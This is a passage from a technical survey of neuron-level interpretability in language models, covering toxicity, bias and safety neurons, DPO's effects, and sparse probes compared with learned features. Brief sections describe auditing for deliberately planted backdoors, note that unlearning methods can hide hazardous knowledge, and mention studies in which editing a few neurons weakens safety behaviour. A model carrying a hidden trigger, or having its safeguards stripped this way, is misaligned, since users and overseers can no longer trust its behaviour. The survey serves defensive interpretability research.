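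The random control is good evidence that units that detect toxic text also help produce it. But AURA's success doesn't show that toxicity is concentrated in a few units, because the method changes so many. By chance, about half of the units unrelated to toxicity would score slightly above 0.5. With 2,500 comments, a typical chance deviation is about 0.014, so such a unit would keep 97% of its value, which would barely affect the model. By contrast, zeroing every unit above 0.5 in MPT-7B raised its perplexity above 1,000.

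AURA also made toxic text much less likely under the models, raising perplexity on it by a median of 193. This is the goal when a model generates text, but it could be a drawback when a model has to classify abusive comments.

### Toxic neurons that preference training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, selected neurons by their output vectors instead of by when they activate. They trained a linear probe on GPT-2 medium's final-layer residual stream to identify toxic Jigsaw comments, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons, out of 98,304, whose output vectors were most closely aligned with the probe's weights. Several of these vectors clearly promote swear words or insults.

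Subtracting a multiple of one such vector, the one for neuron 770 in layer 19, lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke extreme responses. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. The subtraction takes place even when the neuron is inactive, so it differs from ablating the neuron. The result shows that the direction matters for toxicity, but it doesn't establish how much of the toxicity neuron 770 produces.

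Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of teaching a model which of two responses to prefer. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the original model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. Training on pairs of non-toxic and toxic continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, with a perplexity of 23.3.

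DPO barely changed the model's weights. All parameters, including the toxic neurons' input and output vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. But the toxic neurons became less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers together moved the residual stream away from the inputs that activate them. Much of this shift came from neurons that were mostly inactive. GELU gives such a neuron a slightly negative activation, so when training moves its output vector in one direction, the neuron pushes the stream slightly in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

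Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the improvement depends on quieting the toxic neurons. In four models, they took the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe and gave them the average activations they have after DPO, leaving the model otherwise unchanged. They also did this for four much larger groups, described below. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores:

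| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed | Full DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. Yang and colleagues took every neuron whose change under DPO made the residual stream less toxic, as measured by the probe, and sorted them into four groups. The groups depend on whether the neuron's output vector points toward or away from toxicity, and whether its original activation was positive or negative. Together, they make up 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons.

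Changing all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models, and 85% and 94% as much in the other two. It can do better than DPO because it leaves out the neurons whose changes had increased toxicity. However, it also lowered a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia text in every model. In Llama, the measure fell from 0.225 to 0.207, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

Both papers find that DPO makes small changes throughout the network, but they differ on how those changes reduce toxicity. Lee and colleagues argue that the changes keep the toxic neurons' activations low. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that most of the changes work in other ways, including through neurons that directly counteract toxicity. A search for toxic neurons alone would find some in all four models but miss most of what the training did.

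### Neurons for social bias

Vig and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, looked for neurons and attention heads behind gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model might consider "she" more likely than "he". Let $y$ be the probability of the less stereotypical word divided by that of the stereotypical one. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises $y$. To find one neuron's share of this effect, the researchers keep "nurse" in the prompt but give that neuron the activation it would have had with "man". Its indirect effect is

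$$\frac{y_{\text{neuron changed}}}{y_{\text{unchanged}}}-1,$$

so a rise in the ratio from 0.2 to 0.3 is an effect of 0.5.

According to the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), Vig and colleagues found that these effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the same analysis to methods for reducing bias. It found that most of the 2.5% of neurons with the largest effects were in the first two layers, which also changed most during fine-tuning. The first of these layers holds the word embeddings, so not all of these "neurons" are MLP neurons.

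Their early position suggests another explanation. Copying activations from "man" into "nurse" at the embeddings partly turns "nurse" into "man", so a coordinate with a large effect may represent gender in general. The model needs such a coordinate to continue "The man said that" correctly, and deleting it to reduce stereotypes could damage the model's ordinary use of pronouns.

Later work tried to remove bias at the level of single neurons. *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) introduced integrated gap gradients, which score each neuron by its effect on the gap between two probabilities. For the blank in "___ are always too sensitive about things", the gap is the probability of "Women" minus that of "Men". The method adapts the attribution score for knowledge neurons, which measures a neuron's effect on an answer. The paper then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero and notes that a more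 refined intervention might work better.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared this method with one based on activations alone. The second method counts how often each neuron's activation is above zero on stereotyped sentences of various kinds and on Wikipedia text, then selects neurons that are active mainly on one kind of stereotype. The researchers zeroed each method's neurons and tested the models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino on BBQ, a set of questions about two people. In the questions they used, the context doesn't reveal the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The bias score is

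$$s=(1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}}-1\right),$$

where $n_{\text{biased}}$ counts stereotyped answers and $n_{\text{not unknown}}$ counts all answers other than "unknown".

| Model | Unchanged | Neurons selected by activation | Neurons selected by gap gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
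| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer worked better than selecting them by activation in every model, and it transferred from fill-in-the-blank sentences to questions. The activation method was at a disadvantage because zero is not a natural boundary for gated neurons and because stereotyped sentences differ from Wikipedia in style as well as in bias.

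A lower score can also be a sign of damage. A model that answers "unknown" 40% of the time and gives the stereotyped answer in 90% of the other cases scores 0.48, while a model that picks one of the three answers at random scores 0. The 85% reduction in Llama is therefore an improvement only if the model can still answer questions whose context contains the answer.

Different biases share some neurons. Gamboa and colleagues selected 500 neurons for each kind of bias in each language. The bias whose neurons overlapped most with those for other biases was gender, nationality or social class, depending on the model. English and Chinese shared more bias neurons than English and Filipino, perhaps because the models saw much less Filipino in training. A set selected in English may therefore be less useful to speakers of other languages. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) strengthens neurons linked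 to a model's knowledge of bias instead of silencing neurons.

### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied safety behavior more broadly. They first trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then used DPO to make them safer. They trained only a factor that multiplies each neuron's activation, which left the neurons' input and output vectors unchanged and made the models easy to compare. They ranked neurons by the root mean square difference between their activations before and after DPO, over the tokens of the models' responses.

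To test the ranking, they ran the safer model alongside the less safe one and, at every token, copied the top neurons' activations from the safer model into the other. They report that copying about 20,000 neurons (5.7% of those in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) recovered over 90% of the safer model's performance. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only slightly, by at most 0.1 in the instruction-trained models.

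The 90% figure depends on how one counts. The researchers used an automated cost score, on which lower is safer. In Gemma, the score on the benchmark BeaverTails was −8.2 before DPO, −13.6 after it and −12.6 with the copied activations. The last score is 93% of DPO's, but the copying achieved only 81% of DPO's improvement. These are the shares of the improvement on four benchmarks, calculated from the published scores:

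| Benchmark | Llama 2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailBreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

A small share of the neurons thus carries most of the improvement, though often less than 90% of it.

The ranking was very stable. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected sets overlapped by more than 95%. This was much more than the overlap between sets of H-Neurons, partly because ranking neurons by change keeps near-duplicates. The neurons' meanings were less clear, since the output vectors of the top neurons in Llama 2 favored food words, conjunctions or closing brackets, and none of the top tokens related to safety.

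A logistic classifier also used the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of a prompt to predict whether the response would be harmful, before the model had written anything. Its accuracy averaged 79.4% on benchmarks it had not seen in training.

### Whether 5% counts as localization

Twenty thousand neurons is a small part of the network, but far more than the roughly 200 that were enough for subject-verb agreement. In Llama 2, it is an average of 625 per layer. "Safety" also covers many behaviors, from recognizing a request for a weapon to declining politely. We can't tell from the total whether the set consists of many small groups, each involved in a narrow behavior, or one group whose members all contribute a little to everything.

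The random control shows that the selected neurons differ from random ones, but it doesn't account for how much each set changes the model. Chen and colleagues selected the neurons that DPO had changed most, so copying them alters the model far more than copying random ones. A stricter test would compare them with other neurons whose activations change by a similar amount overall.

The copied activations also carry information from neurons outside the selected set. They come from a complete run of the safer model, so the activation of a neuron in layer 30 depends on what that model computed in the first 29 layers. Suppose 1,000 neurons in early layers detect a harmful request and ten late neurons pass the result on. Copying the activations of only those ten would restore the refusal, even though the early neurons detected the harmful request.

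The experiment shows that these neurons are enough to transmit most of the safer behavior. Localization, as Cavus and colleagues use the term, also requires that other neurons could not do the same. A researcher could test this by copying the other 95% of neurons and leaving the selected ones unchanged. If that also made the model safe, the selected 5% would be only one of several sets of neurons that can transmit the behavior. Until someone runs this test, it is more accurate to call the behavior "concentrated" than "localized".

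*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites several later studies that report smaller sets, attributing safety behavior to less than 1% of a model's parameters. A share of parameters is not directly comparable with a share of neurons, and the studies define safe behavior differently.

### Neurons shared with useful abilities

Chen and colleagues repeated their selection on models trained with DPO to be more helpful. About 15,000 neurons appeared in both the safety set and the helpfulness set, whereas two random sets of 20,000 neurons from Llama 2 would share about 1,100. The rankings for reasoning and for extracting information from text were much less similar to the safety ranking, so the overlap isn't just due to neurons that change under any kind of training.

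Safety and helpfulness require different activations of the shared neurons. When Chen and colleagues copied these neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the helpfulness-trained one, the cost score improved by 8.3 to 12.9 points and the helpfulness score fell by 1.1 to 3.5. Copying in the other direction made the model more helpful and less safe. The researchers offer this as an explanation of the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that often comes with safety training.

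Deleting a neuron is therefore a poor way to change one behavior if another depends on it. Dampening the neuron does less harm because it leaves part of the signal. Suau and colleagues suggest intervening only when the model detects a harmful context, which might do even less harm, but they did not test this. Developers can also train selected neurons instead of silencing them. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports safety gains from this approach that depended on choosing the right neurons, not just on updating few of them. In *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, Shi, Jin and colleagues similarly tune neurons that are sensitive to adversarial prompts.

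Overlap can also protect a model. Several studies find that changing a small set of neurons can weaken safety behavior. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method after which weakening safety in this way lowers the model's accuracy on harmless tasks much more.

### Using neurons without training a probe

All the methods above need labeled text, paired sentences or a second model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work without any of these. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open-weight models, based on the passages that most activate each neuron, automated descriptions of it, and readouts of what its output vector contributes to predictions.

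These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, so they respond to more than vocabulary. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, which is expected because a trained classifier can weigh many signals and learn a particular dataset's criteria for harmful text. The neurons are most useful when there are no labeled examples yet.

Shone and Dunlap also steered models with the neurons' output vectors, which worked about as well as trained methods. Lee and colleagues' subtraction of a toxic vector relies on the same idea. In Shone and Dunlap's companion study, neurons rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once. If an output vector mixed unrelated concepts, steering with it would be imprecise.

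Auditing experiments compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately trained hidden behaviors into the finetuned models, such as a backdoor that only a certain trigger activates, and the comparison helped an auditor find these behaviors. The comparison works because finetuning mostly reuses functions that neurons already had, so a neuron description written for the original model still applies. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than accidental ones because they come from a short, focused round of training.

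Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, much as DPO left GPT-2's toxic neurons in place. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer has the knowledge.

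## Sparse probing of neurons compared with learned features

The searches described so far were for concepts in units that a model already has. Many researchers instead train a second network to produce new units, hoping that each will have one meaning. They often use k-sparse probes to check whether this worked.

### How a second network produces latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$, often the residual stream at one token, and computes

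$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that sets many values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. In the basic version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

so the SAE has to reconstruct $x$ while keeping most latents inactive. There are usually many more latents than entries in $x$. If activations really are sums of a few feature directions, the cheapest reconstruction should use those directions as the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

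A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can therefore replace the MLP, and its latents are direct alternatives to the MLP's neurons.

The sparsity penalty can also distort the latents. Every pig is a mammal, so when a "pig" latent is active, leaving the "mammal" latent off reduces the penalty. The "mammal" latent then represents "mammal except pig". Researchers call this feature absorption, and it lowers the recall of a probe that reads only the "mammal" latent.

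### The test in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included sparse probing as one of eight tests for SAEs in *SAEBench*. If a latent captures a concept, a probe that reads only that latent should detect the concept, even though nobody trained the SAE to find it. They built 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, they averaged every latent over a text's tokens and chose the k latents (1, 2 or 5) whose means differed most between the yes and no examples. They then trained a logistic probe on those latents using 4,000 examples.

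Every SAE clearly beat a probe on coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. This is a weak baseline, because the stream's coordinates are largely arbitrary and number only 2,304, compared with up to 65,000 latents. The comparison did not include MLP neurons.

The test also barely distinguished between SAE designs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated it five times on a single SAE with different random seeds. At k = 1, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. In a newer version with 113 tasks, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

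Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features were known. At k = 1, the probes' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. For rare features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to represent, the correlation was 0.01. Probe accuracy therefore reflects the quality of the latents to some extent, but it stops distinguishing between SAEs at fairly small k. At k = 16, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

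### SAE probes and ordinary probes

The 113 tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether SAEs help when the only goal is a good classifier. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods, all of which used the whole residual stream at a text's last token, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, chosen by the difference in their mean activation between classes.

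An SAE can't add information to the vector it receives. It might still arrange the information by concept, which should help most when the training data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested four difficult settings as well as ordinary conditions:

- scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples
- class imbalance, with 5% to 95% of examples positive
- label noise, with up to half the training labels flipped
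- shifted data, where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance by being in another language

For each task in the first two settings, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test AUROC. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes included, which shows what SAEs add for a researcher who has to choose a method without seeing the test results.

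Under ordinary conditions, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, with no meaningful average gain. Validation data would be misleading in the other two settings, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both settings.

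An SAE probe can fail on shifted data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so its concept was narrower than the label suggested.

Kantamneni and colleagues discuss two studies that found an advantage for SAEs. In one of them, Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset. They took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text, and their baseline did the same for each coordinate of the residual stream, which works poorly when coordinates have no meaning of their own. When Kantamneni and colleagues also took maximums over all tokens for SAE probes, the probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. A stronger baseline that learned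 which tokens to attend to reduced this to 8.7%.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes did better on safety-related datasets when they used every latent, reduced each to on or off, and used all tokens. Their baselines used only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried reducing latents to on or off and found that it didn't help significantly.

SAEs did better in one unusual case, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in which many labels were wrong, judging by the majority vote of three language models. On the mislabeled sentences, a single SAE latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did.

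### Transcoder latents that match neurons

These baselines used the whole residual stream, so the results don't show whether latents are better than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares the two directly and finds that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons.

To match them, the paper needs an input direction for each gated neuron. When the gate is open, the activation is roughly $(g_j\cdot x)(v_j\cdot x)$, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is

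$$(v_j\cdot x)\,g_j+(g_j\cdot x)\,v_j.$$

If the two factors are about equally large, this points along $v_j+g_j$ when the activation is positive and along $v_j-g_j$ when it is negative. A latent counts as matching a neuron if its input weights have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with one of these directions and its output vector has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the neuron's. Some analyses use a threshold of 0.7 instead. Two random vectors in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

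These are the shares of matching latents about two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 models, for transcoders with 262,000 latents:

| Model | Share of all latents | Share of latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Matching latents fire much more often than others, so a small part of the dictionary accounts for most of the activity. Larger models have more neurons to match, which helps explain the rise in the first column. In early layers of Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations is close to zero.

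Latents that match neurons are also more likely to reappear when the transcoder is retrained with a different random seed. In transcoders with a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred, and nearly half of those matched a neuron. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond SAEs* that SAEs for image and language models also vary between training runs. A latent that scores well on a probe may therefore have no counterpart when the dictionary is retrained.

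### The same 113 tasks for neurons and transcoders

On the 113 tasks, neurons split by sign had a higher average AUROC than transcoder latents in all nine model-transcoder pairings. The table shows four of these pairings. A "win" is a lead of more than 0.005 at k = 1.

| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 | Wins for neurons / transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
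| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 79 / 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70 / 18 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 83 / 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 | 87 / 8 |

For each task, the scores come from the layer that did best on the test data, so they are slightly too high for both neurons and learned features.

Neurons may have an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with what they represent. Most neurons activate at least slightly on any token, and a probe can use small differences in activation. But only about 150 of the 262,000 latents in this Gemma 3 4B transcoder are active on a typical token. A latent for a narrow concept is inactive on most texts, so it can't help rank them on a broad property such as sentiment.

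### High scores for units that mean something else

Transcoders consistently won on one type of task, detecting the compound words from Gurnee and colleagues' experiments. The paper therefore repeated the test on 1,500 word pairs from web text, again with negative examples that contained only one of the two words. It then checked the text that most strongly activated the best single unit, to see whether it contained the word pair:

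| Units | AUROC at k = 1 in the first six layers | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 0.873–0.957 | 20.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, other neurons | 0.723–0.873 | 0.9% |

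In the two dense models, almost no word pair had a neuron that responded to it more strongly than to anything else. In Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons in routed experts matched 20.1% of the pairs. Each layer has about 90,000 such neurons, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, so the model has much more room for narrow detectors.

This difference doesn't show up in the probe scores. Qwen's neurons scored at least as well as Gemma 4's expert neurons in five of the six layers, yet matched far fewer pairs. A second Qwen transcoder had a similar AUROC to the one in the table but matched only 2.6% of pairs. The paper therefore warns that a sparse probe can score well even when no unit represents the concept.

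The check is strict because it uses only one example per unit. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" would fail it, since they respond more strongly to some other sequences. Several neurons could therefore represent a pair together even if the result is 0%.

The same problem affects SAE latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated AI-generated from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI-generated texts were more likely to end with a period.

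Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units by testing whether people could see what each one responds to. They ran three experiments with 481 participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants had to recognize a common pattern in the images that most activated a unit and apply it to new images. Directions found by dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, were consistently easier to interpret than neurons, especially in deeper layers.

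*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used an AI judge for a similar task on language models and got a different result. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the judge saw only their strongest activations, but did worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. The studies differ in their models, methods and judges, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

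### Scores from random weights

If a probe's score reflects what an SAE has learned, the score should fall when part of the SAE is random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with either $W_{\text{enc}}$ or $W_{\text{dec}}$ fixed at random values. In one comparison at k = 1, accuracy was 0.70 for the fully trained SAE, 0.70 with a random $W_{\text{dec}}$, and 0.65 with a random $W_{\text{enc}}$. Guessing would give 0.50.

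The random $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the more revealing control because it leaves the SAE able to learn little more than a threshold for each latent. A probe's only input is $z$, which doesn't depend directly on $W_{\text{dec}}$, so an SAE with a random $W_{\text{dec}}$ can still learn when each latent should fire.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary alone can inflate probing scores, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. Such a correlation can persist on new text, so testing on unseen examples doesn't remove it. A simple calculation suggests the effect is small. If a concept is one direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, the best of 2,304 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with it, and the best of 73,728, the number of latents in these SAEs, about 0.09. Real activations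 vary much more in some directions than in others, which could make the larger pool's advantage larger or smaller.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model itself, training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. An AI model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would fire. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate as those for SAEs trained on the real models. Latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, even in late layers, whereas those from trained models became less tied to single tokens as depth increased. The study focused on these descriptions and on reconstruction rather than sparse probing, but a latent that responds to one keyword could also do well on a probing task such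 as recognizing a programming language.

### Equal k with unequal numbers of units

Probes compared at equal k use the same number of inputs but select them from different numbers of candidates. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, a one-unit probe can choose from 20,480 neurons split by sign or from 262,144 transcoder latents. If the transcoder does better, as it did on word pairs, the reason may be better latents or just more candidates. A researcher could test this by repeating the selection on random subsets of 20,480 latents, or by comparing the transcoder with an equally wide one whose input weights are random.

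There are fewer neurons than dictionary features, so the neurons' lead on the 113 tasks can't come from having more candidates to choose from. The lead is therefore good evidence that predicting these labels from a few units doesn't require a dictionary. It doesn't show that the selected neurons represent the concepts, as the word pairs demonstrate.

Comparing probes at equal k also doesn't account for what goes into each unit. A probe on a few neurons can hardly build a feature the model never formed, such as the "red triangle" in the earlier example, but a dictionary can already contain one. If red triangles are common, one latent for the combination takes less activity than two separate ones, so training may create it. A probe with k = 1 would then find "red triangle" in the dictionary, although the model represents only "red" and "triangle" separately.

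## Whether MLP neurons hold concepts in superposition

Researchers turned from neurons to learned dictionaries largely because they believed that MLP layers hold features in superposition. In October and November 2026, several researchers disputed this. Their objections concern different steps of the usual argument, which runs as follows:

1. A language model uses more features than its MLP layers have neurons.
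2. The neuron basis is privileged, so training would give each feature its own neuron if there were enough neurons.
3. Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.
4. Therefore features share neurons, in superposition.

Nobody has counted the features in a layer of a real language model, so the argument that a layer has more features than neurons is based on neurons seeming to have several meanings.

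### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Researchers first studied polysemantic neurons closely in the image classifier InceptionV1. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), these neurons were a major obstacle to explaining the network, and researchers suspected superposition. Cammarata, who worked on the original studies, now thinks that suspicion was mistaken.

Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, the mixtures should have remained, because the retrained network had no more neurons.

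This is an objection to step 2, since it shows that training can produce mixed neurons even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Language models may still have too few, because a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes may need far fewer features than one that predicts text on any subject.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing "car" in a combination that later neurons could use. But no later neuron uses that combination, so storing the feature there has no benefit. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with this pattern.

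### Unrelated inputs or related offshoots

The objection to step 3 is that most neurons in modern language models don't respond to unrelated inputs. Cammarata counts the two signs of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Evaluations in 2023 found far fewer interpretable neurons. Anthropic researchers could not form a hypothesis about the median neuron of a one-layer model, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. The models, tools and criteria all changed between these evaluations, so the difference doesn't measure how much cleaner the neurons themselves became.

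Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Other apparent mixtures were artifacts of the analysis. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things, but it was often responding to contexts where "boat" was the next word, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

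The 90% figure depends on several choices, as Cammarata acknowledges, including how weak an activation can be and still count. The Titanic neuron's weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines, and people may disagree about whether that is still one job. The share also varies with depth. If a few early layers were full of neurons like the one in Pythia 70M that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the overall average might not fall much. But the average could hardly be 90% if a whole quarter of the network were like that, and Gurnee and colleagues thought superposition in Pythia was strongest in the first quarter.

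It also matters whether one counts neurons or poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. In the simplest toy model of superposition, one dimension stores two features, one at each sign. Each pole would look perfectly clean on its own, yet the dimension holds twice as many features as it could without superposition. A single pole can also combine two different cases. A gated neuron's activation is the product of two factors, so a positive activation can come from two positive factors or two negative ones. Gerstner and Schütze distinguish all four sign combinations and find that they sometimes have quite different functions.

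### Ignoring weak activations

Researchers could reasonably ignore the extra meanings that appear in a neuron's weak activations if those activations don't matter to the model. Tigges and colleagues tested whether they matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. At each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

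They did not apply this rule to a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them, so it still does well with a small minority of its activations.

A small rise in average loss can hide serious damage to rare features, though. If the model's loss is 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If losing a feature adds 3 to the loss on one token in 10,000, it raises the average by 0.0003. The model could lose more than 190 such features and stay within 2.9%. Toy models predict that rare features are the ones that will share neurons, so a better test would measure the loss on tokens where a rare concept matters.

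We also can't tell how many meanings a neuron has from its sparse activity. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the expert neurons at each token, so an average neuron was kept on about one in 13 of the tokens its expert received. Few concepts as narrow as the Titanic are that common, even among the tokens routed to one expert. Many of the strong activations must therefore come from neurons with broad functions or from responses that a narrow description would leave out.

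The researchers tested how much their descriptions leave out. An AI model used a neuron's description to predict its strong activations token by token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions. This undid 73% of the damage from ablation that such a replacement could have undone. The descriptions thus capture much of what strong activations contribute to the network's performance, and probably less of what weak ones contribute.

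Tigges and colleagues argue that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions that researchers can describe, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap object to step 3 differently, by examining what each neuron writes rather than what activates it. For example, the Llama neuron for "John" activates in unrelated contexts (password crackers and the Gospels) but makes the same contribution in both.

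This distinction makes superposition easier to test. Suppose a neuron helps represent both "social security" and "prime factors", and the model has to write different information for each. The neuron has only one output vector, so that vector must contain part of both. Whenever the text mentions social security, the neuron also adds information about prime factors, which other neurons then have to cancel. If many unrelated features share neurons this way, single neurons should often add unrelated concepts at the same time.

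Shone and Dunlap found that this happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

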